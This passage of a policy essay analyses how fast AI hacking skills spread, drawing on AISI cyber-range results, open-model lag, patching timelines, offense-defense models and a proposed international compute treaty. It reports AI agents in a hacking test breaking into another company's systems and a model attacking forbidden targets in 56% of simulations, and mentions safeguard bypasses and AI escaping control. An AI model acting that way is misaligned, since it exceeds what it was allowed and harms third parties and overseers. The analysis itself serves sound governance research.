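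Choosing customers carefully also doesn't address the risk from the developer's own copies. Before Astra's release, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then simulated a similar situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. That is encouraging, although a model may behave differently outside a test.

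### How well the models attack networks

The developers' claims are stronger evidence because others have checked them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model gets in taking one over. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The next best model completed half the steps on average.

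| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

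With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The results on Zero Energy, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, are much clearer. That network was far better protected than The Last Ones, and its designers hadn't planted a route for an attacker to find. The institute spent five months building it, and the models solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

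All these networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. Nobody was watching Zero Energy for intruders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. But the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks Zero Energy may have been more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

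The pace of change is harder to measure than the skill itself. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the faster trend. But only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the tasks can't show how much better those models are.

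### How restriction wears out

A developer that keeps a model to itself can still lose control of it through theft. Something similar happened to the US National Security Agency, which kept a method of breaking into Windows computers for its own use until a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Attackers used the method in WannaCry, a program that spread around the world that May and disrupted British hospitals, and in another program, NotPetya, in June. If one of the most secretive organisations in the world could lose such a tool, a company with thousands of staff and many outside suppliers could lose a model.

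Thieves can use an AI model without stealing it if they have access to someone else's account. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's security staff recently found attackers stealing the access keys that let customers use AI models, then using those keys to pay for AI to search for more keys. A developer can immediately cancel a stolen key but not a stolen copy of the model.

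Rivals can also imitate a model by collecting its answers and training their own models on them, which AI researchers call distillation. Restricting access helps by limiting the answers rivals can collect. Imitation may also work less well for the hardest skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trails the best American ones by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

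Even without theft or imitation, other developers make the same discoveries, and the cost of reaching a given level of skill keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.6 million four years later, even if the price of computing stayed the same.

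Restricting access to a model permanently stops working once somebody publishes an equally skilled open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can't monitor such a model, ban its users or withdraw it, and people can often remove its safeguards. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That estimate is based on an index of general ability rather than hacking, and it could understate the gap if developers of open models train them to do well on familiar tests.

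In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking skill directly and estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks that each test one skill, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network attack, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on only a few networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

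The institute warns that this lag does not show how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. If the same lag of four to seven months applied, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. Kimi K3 became the best open model for hacking in July, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was still significantly below the newest closed models when British and American officials tested it. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

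Open models are also cheap to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek did not get as far, but an attacker with $85 could use it to make one attempt on each of 71 companies.

Criminals already seem to prefer this trade-off. In July 2026 someone published ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models carry out break-ins, supposedly for authorised security tests. By August attackers were using it against banks, hospitals and governments. The FBI found that most of them ran it on cheap Chinese models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Some attackers controlled a target's systems less than three hours after choosing it. The program's author withdrew it in October, but copies and a paid version kept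 spreading. So restricting Mythos Preview and Astra didn't prevent widespread automated attacks, though it may have kept the attackers from using much better models.

### What defenders can do in a few months

A lag of four to seven months is useful only if defenders can repair many flaws in that time. Repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Within about two months, the first 50 or so partners in Anthropic's programme had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 200 each. People then have to check that each flaw is real, tell whoever maintains the software, write a repair and get it installed. If checking and repairing one flaw takes two working days, 10,000 of them would keep 90 people busy for a year. Microsoft could spare that many people, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program in the evenings has no staff to assign.

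Installing a repair is often the longest delay. WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had repaired 59 days earlier, and many computers were still unrepaired when NotPetya struck six weeks later. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which predates the new models, found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already known to exploit and for which a repair was available. About 8% were still open after a year.

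A rough calculation from those figures shows how much repair different lags would allow. It assumes a steady pace of repair up to day 55 and a slower steady pace afterwards. The last column includes 90 days for the software's maker to write the repair, the deadline that Google's flaw-hunting team usually sets.

| Time until attackers have an equal model | Still open if the repair exists on day one | Still open if the repair takes 90 days to write |
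|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 34% | 69% |
| 7 months | 20% | 34% |
| 12 months | 8% | 14% |

An extra three months therefore makes a large difference, though it doesn't get anyone close to finishing. The figures could be too pessimistic, because AI can write repairs as well as find flaws, and organisations may hurry more in an emergency. They could also be too optimistic, because they are calculated as if defenders find every flaw on the first day. Most organisations are also slow to begin, so the 69% is probably too low.

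Publishing a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, because a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between a repair's release and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Giving defenders a head start in finding flaws can therefore leave the organisations slowest to install repairs worse off for a while, because attackers learn of flaws that nobody was exploiting before.

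This is why the NCSC wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. Hardly any can do that for everything they own. But some of the NCSC's other advice also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, such as disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, taking old equipment offline, watching for intruders and keeping tested backups. A hospital could do much of this in seven months without waiting for anyone to fix the flaws, though it would need money and staff. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for local governments, small banks and similar organisations, but those tools won't replace an old scanner that can't run newer software.

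### When better tools favour the defender

If everyone eventually gets the same tools, it is not obvious whether attackers or defenders will gain. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when both sides invest more, rather than whether a particular technology favours one side. They found that in several cases extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

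In their example from land warfare, one army defends a border against another. If both armies are tiny, neither can do much. If both grow, the attacker can break through places the defender has left unguarded. Once the defender has enough troops to guard the whole border, further growth on both sides no longer helps the attacker.

Flaws in software can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share *p* of them, and defenders repair everything they find. The attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss, which on average is

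100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If attackers' and defenders' tools improve equally, the number of usable flaws rises until each side can find half of all flaws, then falls. A head start helps defenders avoid the worst of this. If they can already find 90% of flaws when attackers can find 50%, only 5 flaws out of 100 remain usable, instead of 25. Developers who restrict their models are in effect trying to give defenders that head start and then keep them ahead.

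Finding more flaws may bring defenders no benefit if some computers don't get the repairs. Suppose both sides find 90% of the flaws but each repair reaches only 80% of computers. A typical computer then has about 25 flaws that attackers know how to use, as many as when both sides found only half. Getting repairs installed can therefore help defenders more than a better model would.

The assumption that the two sides search independently is probably too pessimistic. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and whoever had the model first will have repaired many of those the other side finds. But programmers keep writing code with new flaws, and an attacker may need only one. If each side finds 99% of the flaws, the chance that at least one usable flaw remains is still 63%. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument gives a reason to expect defence to win in the long run, but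 it doesn't show how long the dangerous middle period will last.

### Whether to restrict, adapt or build defences

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about how hard to resist the spread of dangerous models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, makes the strongest case for resisting it. They want governments to treat AI somewhat as they treat nuclear and biological materials. Developers would guard their models against theft, states would track the chips needed to build them (a measure closer to a limit on training), and nobody would publish the weights of a model that could help terrorists cause mass casualties.

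They are particularly worried about power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Some of these can't shut down for repairs, and others depend on software whose makers have gone out of business. The repair figures support this concern. A model that spread everywhere in four months would reach attackers long before such systems were ready, and for some, seven months or even seven years wouldn't be enough.

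Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued in an April 2025 essay that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to the misuse of AI, mainly because each capability gets cheaper over time. Only a few companies can reach it at first, but later hundreds can, and eventually anyone with ordinary equipment. An authority trying to prevent its spread would have to watch more and more people, which leads toward Bostrom's Panopticon. Toner would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare.

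Toner's proposal fits cyber skills well, since people know how to do the necessary preparation. Its weakness is that nobody has to use the extra time to prepare. A six-month delay achieves nothing if governments and companies don't act, and hospitals and water companies often lack both the staff and the budget to act quickly. The buffer is also getting shorter, if AISI's two measurements reflect a trend.

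*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because a few companies would control a technology that everyone depends on. They prefer resilience, meaning the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm from any source. They think misuse is usually best stopped after the model has produced its output. Email filters and browsers can block a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, but a model can't determine the purpose of a polite email it is asked to write. They also point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have so far helped defenders a good deal.

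The events of 2026 support their warning about power. Two companies decided which banks, hospitals and countries would be protected first, and one of them would not publish the full list. The US government then showed that it could overrule them. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5, which had most cyber work blocked. The only way the company could comply quickly was to shut both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which seemed to be that the safeguards could be bypassed, though the bypass exposed only minor, known flaws.

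That account comes from a company with an interest in the outcome, and officials may have known something they didn't share. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that the government let selected organisations use Mythos again two weeks later. Still, a single letter had cut off defenders around the world within hours, without public reasons or independent review. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Nobody could have cut off access to an open-weight model in this way. That makes such models dangerous, but Narayanan and Kapoor also see it as part of their value.

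Their confidence in resilience depends partly on their expectation that people will adopt AI slowly, because organisations take years to change how they work. Slow adoption would leave time to adjust. Attackers may move faster, since they don't need approval from a safety committee. ARTEX went from publication to use in real attacks in about a month.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more weight on what people choose to invent. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants faster development of technologies that make attacks harder without giving anyone central control, such as better protection against airborne disease and secure software. The relevant tools include mathematical proofs that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, and hardware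 that users can check for themselves.

Such proofs are more purely defensive than a model that finds flaws, because they help an attacker very little. But they take a lot of work to produce, they cover only the properties somebody thought to specify, and most of the world's software was written without them. Replacing that software would take far longer than a few months, even if AI did much of it. Buterin's approach could make the dangerous middle period shorter or less severe, but something else has to protect people until the defences are in place.

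For a single model over a single year, the four positions are less opposed than they look. Toner can support withholding Mythos Preview for a while, and Narayanan and Kapoor want the same repairs that the delay makes possible. They disagree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly about what to do when the delay ends. For hacking skills, the evidence favours letting it end, because keeping an old capability scarce would require ever wider control, while each month of repairs makes that capability less dangerous. The case for a longer delay is much stronger for infrastructure that nobody can repair in time.

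### Damage that people can undo

Society can tolerate unusually many failures here because people can repair software after an attack. After NotPetya disabled the shipping company Maersk's computers around the world in 2017, staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. They were lucky that a power cut had taken a machine in Ghana offline, because it held the only surviving copy of one essential set of records. Others can also learn from an attack which flaw to fix. Software is easy to copy, which spreads the danger but also lets one fix protect millions of machines at almost no extra expense.

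Nothing comparable is possible for people who die in a pandemic. A virus also keeps spreading while scientists look for a vaccine, which then has to be manufactured and given to each person separately.

Cybercrime causes large but bearable losses. Anthropic cites an uncertain estimate that it costs the world around $500 billion a year, about 0.4% of world output. To reach Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation, cybercrime would have to become about 120 times as costly and stay at that level for over a decade, despite everything people did in response. So although many attacks succeed every day, the world is still far from needing an authority that stops 99.9% of them.

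Some harm from cyberattacks is permanent, however. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. WannaCry led British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and a longer attack on more hospitals would kill patients. Large electrical transformers can take a year or more to replace, so an attack that destroyed many of them could leave a region without reliable power for months. The worst case would be simultaneous attacks on power, water, payments and communications in many countries, because restoring one of them usually depends on the others. Backups and manual controls reduce that risk even if attackers already have a dangerous model, when further restrictions on models would come too late.

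Hacking skills therefore call for fairly modest control. A few developers have to guard their newest models and choose their first customers carefully until others have had time to fix security flaws. Governments have good reason to set rules for this so that it doesn't depend on the companies' judgement or a sudden letter. Nobody has to watch what individuals do at home. But this argument covers only the damage a model can do by breaking into computers. The same general-purpose models are also getting better at biology, and a delay of a few months would help much less if one of them could teach a novice to make a pandemic virus.

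## A treaty on AI computing power

Keeping a finished model away from most users delays the spread of its capabilities by a few months, because other developers soon train models that are just as good. Some researchers want governments to act earlier and limit the training itself. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which cost roughly $30,000 each and come mostly from Taiwan. A treaty that gave governments control over how people use those chips could both slow the race between developers and stop the resulting capabilities from spreading.

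Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban such AI until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. According to the commentary, nobody can be allowed to break the ban even once, so the treaty has to meet the same standard as protection against a recipe for ruin.

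### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by size. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it involves.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Anyone may do it without asking |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run beforehand and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with occasional exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

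Developers have already trained models above the upper limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty wouldn't try to stop people from using them. It would ban further training of older models beyond 10^23 operations, to prevent large improvements.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it. They chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and waiting until afterwards may be too late.

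For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the site, and either could refuse permission. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

### Registering the chips

Governments can hardly enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are. The draft measures chips' computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. Chips count as one group if they work together or have fast connections between them, so an owner couldn't escape the rule by dividing a data centre into small pieces.

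Governments would have 120 days to find the chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would need approval before moving any registered chips. Broken chips would count as working until somebody certified their destruction.

The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries could later join. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day. Its director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

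In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a system closer to the nuclear model. Hardware would report its own use to an international agency, which could lower the limit on computation as training methods improved. This would need fewer on-site inspectors, but it depends on hardware that its owners can't tamper with. Scher and colleagues consider such technology too immature to rely on, so they start with physical access.

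### Limits on research

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let people train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a limit on chips alone would still let people reach superintelligence through better methods.

Governments would monitor compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. They would have to watch perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, far fewer than the eight billion people under Bostrom's Panopticon. But these researchers would be under suspicion for what they know and think about, and inspectors can't detect a forbidden idea as easily as they can count chips.

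Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means", presumably including sabotage and military force. As in 1946, punishing a great power could mean war.

### Why more competitors take less care

The treaty is meant to solve the two problems together because each makes the other worse. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed part of the reason in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

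Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so a higher *e* means more hostility.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat only if

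*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore take full safety precautions only if its lead is at least *e*. With more teams, the gap between the best two is smaller on average (*μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams), so the winner takes less care. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Number of teams | *e* = ¼*μ* | *e* = ½*μ* | *e* = *μ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 42% | 67% |
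| 5 | 45% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 82% | 91% |

These aren't forecasts, since the model assumes that somebody always builds the AI and that a team can remove all the danger by going slowly enough. The second assumption seems to favor a monopoly, because a single team with no rivals would then be perfectly safe. MIRI's researchers reject that assumption. They think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, however slowly they go, so they don't want even one team to build it.

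In the model, the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Inspections that reveal who is ahead could therefore make a race more dangerous unless the treaty also stops it.

However, a large lead can be more dangerous than a small one. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled races between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) and found that a state far behind a bitter enemy may take the greatest risks. If it regards defeat as almost as bad as catastrophe, it has little to lose by gambling. Export controls that widen one country's lead could make the leader more careful and its rival more reckless.

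Wider access also makes a pause harder to maintain. If each developer able to break a pause has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the probability that the pause holds is 90% with two such developers, 60% with ten and 8% with 50. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint pause without worldwide enforcement.

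### How quickly a limit on computation wears out

The greatest technical threat to the treaty is that people keep finding ways to train models with less computation. At the historical rate for language models that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22. If the requirement fell to a sixth each year, it would take about 8 × 10^20.

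The table converts this into the number of H100s needed to finish the run in 90 days, with the chips running at half their maximum speed.

| Years from now | Operations, falling threefold a year | H100s needed | Operations, falling sixfold a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 260 | 10^24 | 260 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 29 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 0.2 |
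| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 0.4 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 0.006 |

At first, an illegal run of this size would need a small data centre costing about $8 million. After about two and a half years at the threefold rate, it would fit within the 16 chips that anyone may own. At the sixfold rate, this would take little more than a year and a half, and by the fourth year one powerful gaming computer might be enough. Lowering the thresholds would keep the ban formally in force, but inspectors would have to watch offices and universities, and eventually homes, which is the kind of surveillance the treaty was meant to make unnecessary. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

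How soon this would happen is uncertain. The threefold rate comes from the 2024 study by Epoch AI's researchers and their colleagues, which estimated a range from a little under twofold to a little over fivefold a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the gains appear only in large training runs, and that progress for small models has been far slower. If they are right, the bottom rows of the table are much too pessimistic, because those rows assume that every improvement works just as well on a few chips.

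Averages also hide sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. Inspectors would have very little warning of another invention like that.

The treaty would have more time if superintelligence needed far more than the legal limit of 10^24 operations, which it might. If it would take 10^27 with today's methods, and that requirement fell threefold a year, reaching the limit would take more than six years. The treaty's research restrictions could also slow the decline. If they reduced it to 1.2-fold a year, the first hundredfold fall would take 25 years instead of about four. So over a long pause, the research restrictions matter more than the exact threshold, although inspectors would find them the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

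### Deterring rivals instead of agreeing with them

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat competition and proliferation separately. They don't expect great powers to agree to stop competing. Instead, each would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give a rival overwhelming power, or that the rival might lose control of. Sabotage could mean secretly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme case, bombing a data centre. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation.

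Rival states would still share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to do this through controls on chips and models, and by having AI companies screen for misuse, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. The arrangement resembles the nuclear bargain between the superpowers.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, so it needs to know how far the project has got. A government that misjudged this could attack a harmless data centre and start a war, or wait too long.

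Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep terrorists out, but poor enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. That could be a narrow range, and improvements in security would tend to close it. They compared four possible futures:

| Future | AI escapes control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
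|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements, and they work for the institute that wants the halt. The low rating for the risk of war under a halt seems particularly generous, since enforcing the treaty may also require force. But the table shows why they don't think sabotage is enough. Sabotage could keep rivals from racing, but a slow and cautious project could still lose control of its AI.

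### Whether inspectors could find the chips

In some ways, chips are easier to control than plutonium. Few factories can make the best ones. Chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them as they count fuel rods, without the measurement errors that occur at large plutonium plants.

But the world has so many of these chips that even a small missing share could do a lot of computing. Suppose there are 10 million H100s or their equivalent, and governments fail to find 1%. The missing 100,000 could finish a run of 10^24 operations in about six hours. In three months, they could perform nearly 400 times as many operations. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on locating existing chips as well as tracking new ones, and don't trust governments to volunteer the information. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some.

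A site running 100,000 chips would need as much electricity as a small city, and intelligence agencies would probably notice it. A site with 260 chips might use no more than a large supermarket. Verification therefore works best while dangerous training requires huge data centres, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve and need fewer chips.

The treaty would keep existing chips in working data centres so that people could go on using today's AI. A government that withdrew could therefore start training AI in those data centres at once. If members had destroyed the chips and closed the factories, that government might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter warning time because a stricter treaty would cost more and be even less likely to win support.

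### Who would control the controllers

The draft gives the United States and China a great deal of power over other countries. New policies require both to agree, and either can veto the technical body. The council also approves inspections of suspicious sites, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Baruch fought over a similar veto in 1946. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by letting each country use its own satellites and spies, but a smaller country that suspected the United States or China would have few options.

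Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. A private company might build superintelligence controlled by between one and ten people, who could then rule permanently. Their treaty would at least give governments time to decide who should hold such power.

That reply works only if somebody would otherwise succeed in building a superintelligence that obeys its owners. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly, or to remain one technology among many, would object that the treaty is sure to concentrate power now in order to prevent a concentration that might never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to nonproliferation, would probably make this objection.

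The case also depends on whether powerful AI would favour attackers. If defenders could use it just as effectively, wide access would let many people check one another, and concentrating access would mostly add danger. But if one person could use it to make a weapon that nobody can stop, each new user adds a possible attacker, and limiting access to a few accountable governments may be the lesser evil. Barnett and Scher expect biological weapons to be much easier to make than to defend against. Respirators and germicidal lamps could eventually weaken that argument for airborne diseases.

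A halt also differs from a monopoly because the two governments could forbid superintelligence, but neither would have it. That is much less dangerous than letting one of them build it, provided that neither cheats. If one did, the treaty would have removed most of the competitors that could have resisted it.

### What a pause would cost

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI and building systems for narrow purposes such as driving. They would lose any benefits that better general models might have brought, for example in medicine. How long a pause is worthwhile depends on the size of that loss.

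Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live and that rushing ahead has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a figure that Scher and colleagues say many experts find plausible. Each person would then lose an average of four years to the danger. Suppose also that people lose 1% of the value of their remaining lives, or 0.4 years, for every year of delay. This is about 1.5 times the loss that Clancy's figures imply for a year without any new science. For people alive today, a pause that removed all the danger would stop being worthwhile after ten years, and one that removed half would stop being worthwhile after five.

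Somebody who cares about future generations could justify a much longer pause. With the danger put at 1%, the same calculation gives a limit of one year. People therefore disagree about the treaty largely because they disagree about how likely disaster is without it, and experts' estimates vary enormously.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has proposed anything like the MIRI treaty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that a court couldn't enforce. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

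A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their companies report incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

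On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he also expected the two countries to share methods of testing models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that major military operations should always involve a human decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

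These are useful steps, but none limits training. Each government can warn the other about an accident without giving up any chance of winning. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The superpowers found it easier to cooperate on nuclear weapons once both had them.

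Washington has meanwhile been using chip controls to compete with China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. China threatened to retaliate. The rule gives officials practice at tracking chips, which a treaty would require, but it also gives China more reason to build its own supply chain. If China succeeds, future inspectors will have more factories to monitor.

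### The companies' calls to slow down

The developers have gone further than the governments, at least in what they say. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model from November until at least January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to help improve later ones.

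Amodei wants Congress to make such limits compulsory. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* says he considered two kinds of law. One would limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI. The other, which he prefers, would stop them from training or releasing models above a certain level of ability until they had suitable safeguards. A limit on ability would not restrict harmless large models or become outdated as methods improved. But a developer may discover a model's abilities only after training it, which is why MIRI's researchers chose to limit computation.

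OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and letting companies raise the limit in stages as their safeguards improved. They suggested measuring ability roughly by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that companies calculate this in different ways, so an inspector couldn't yet use it to compare them.

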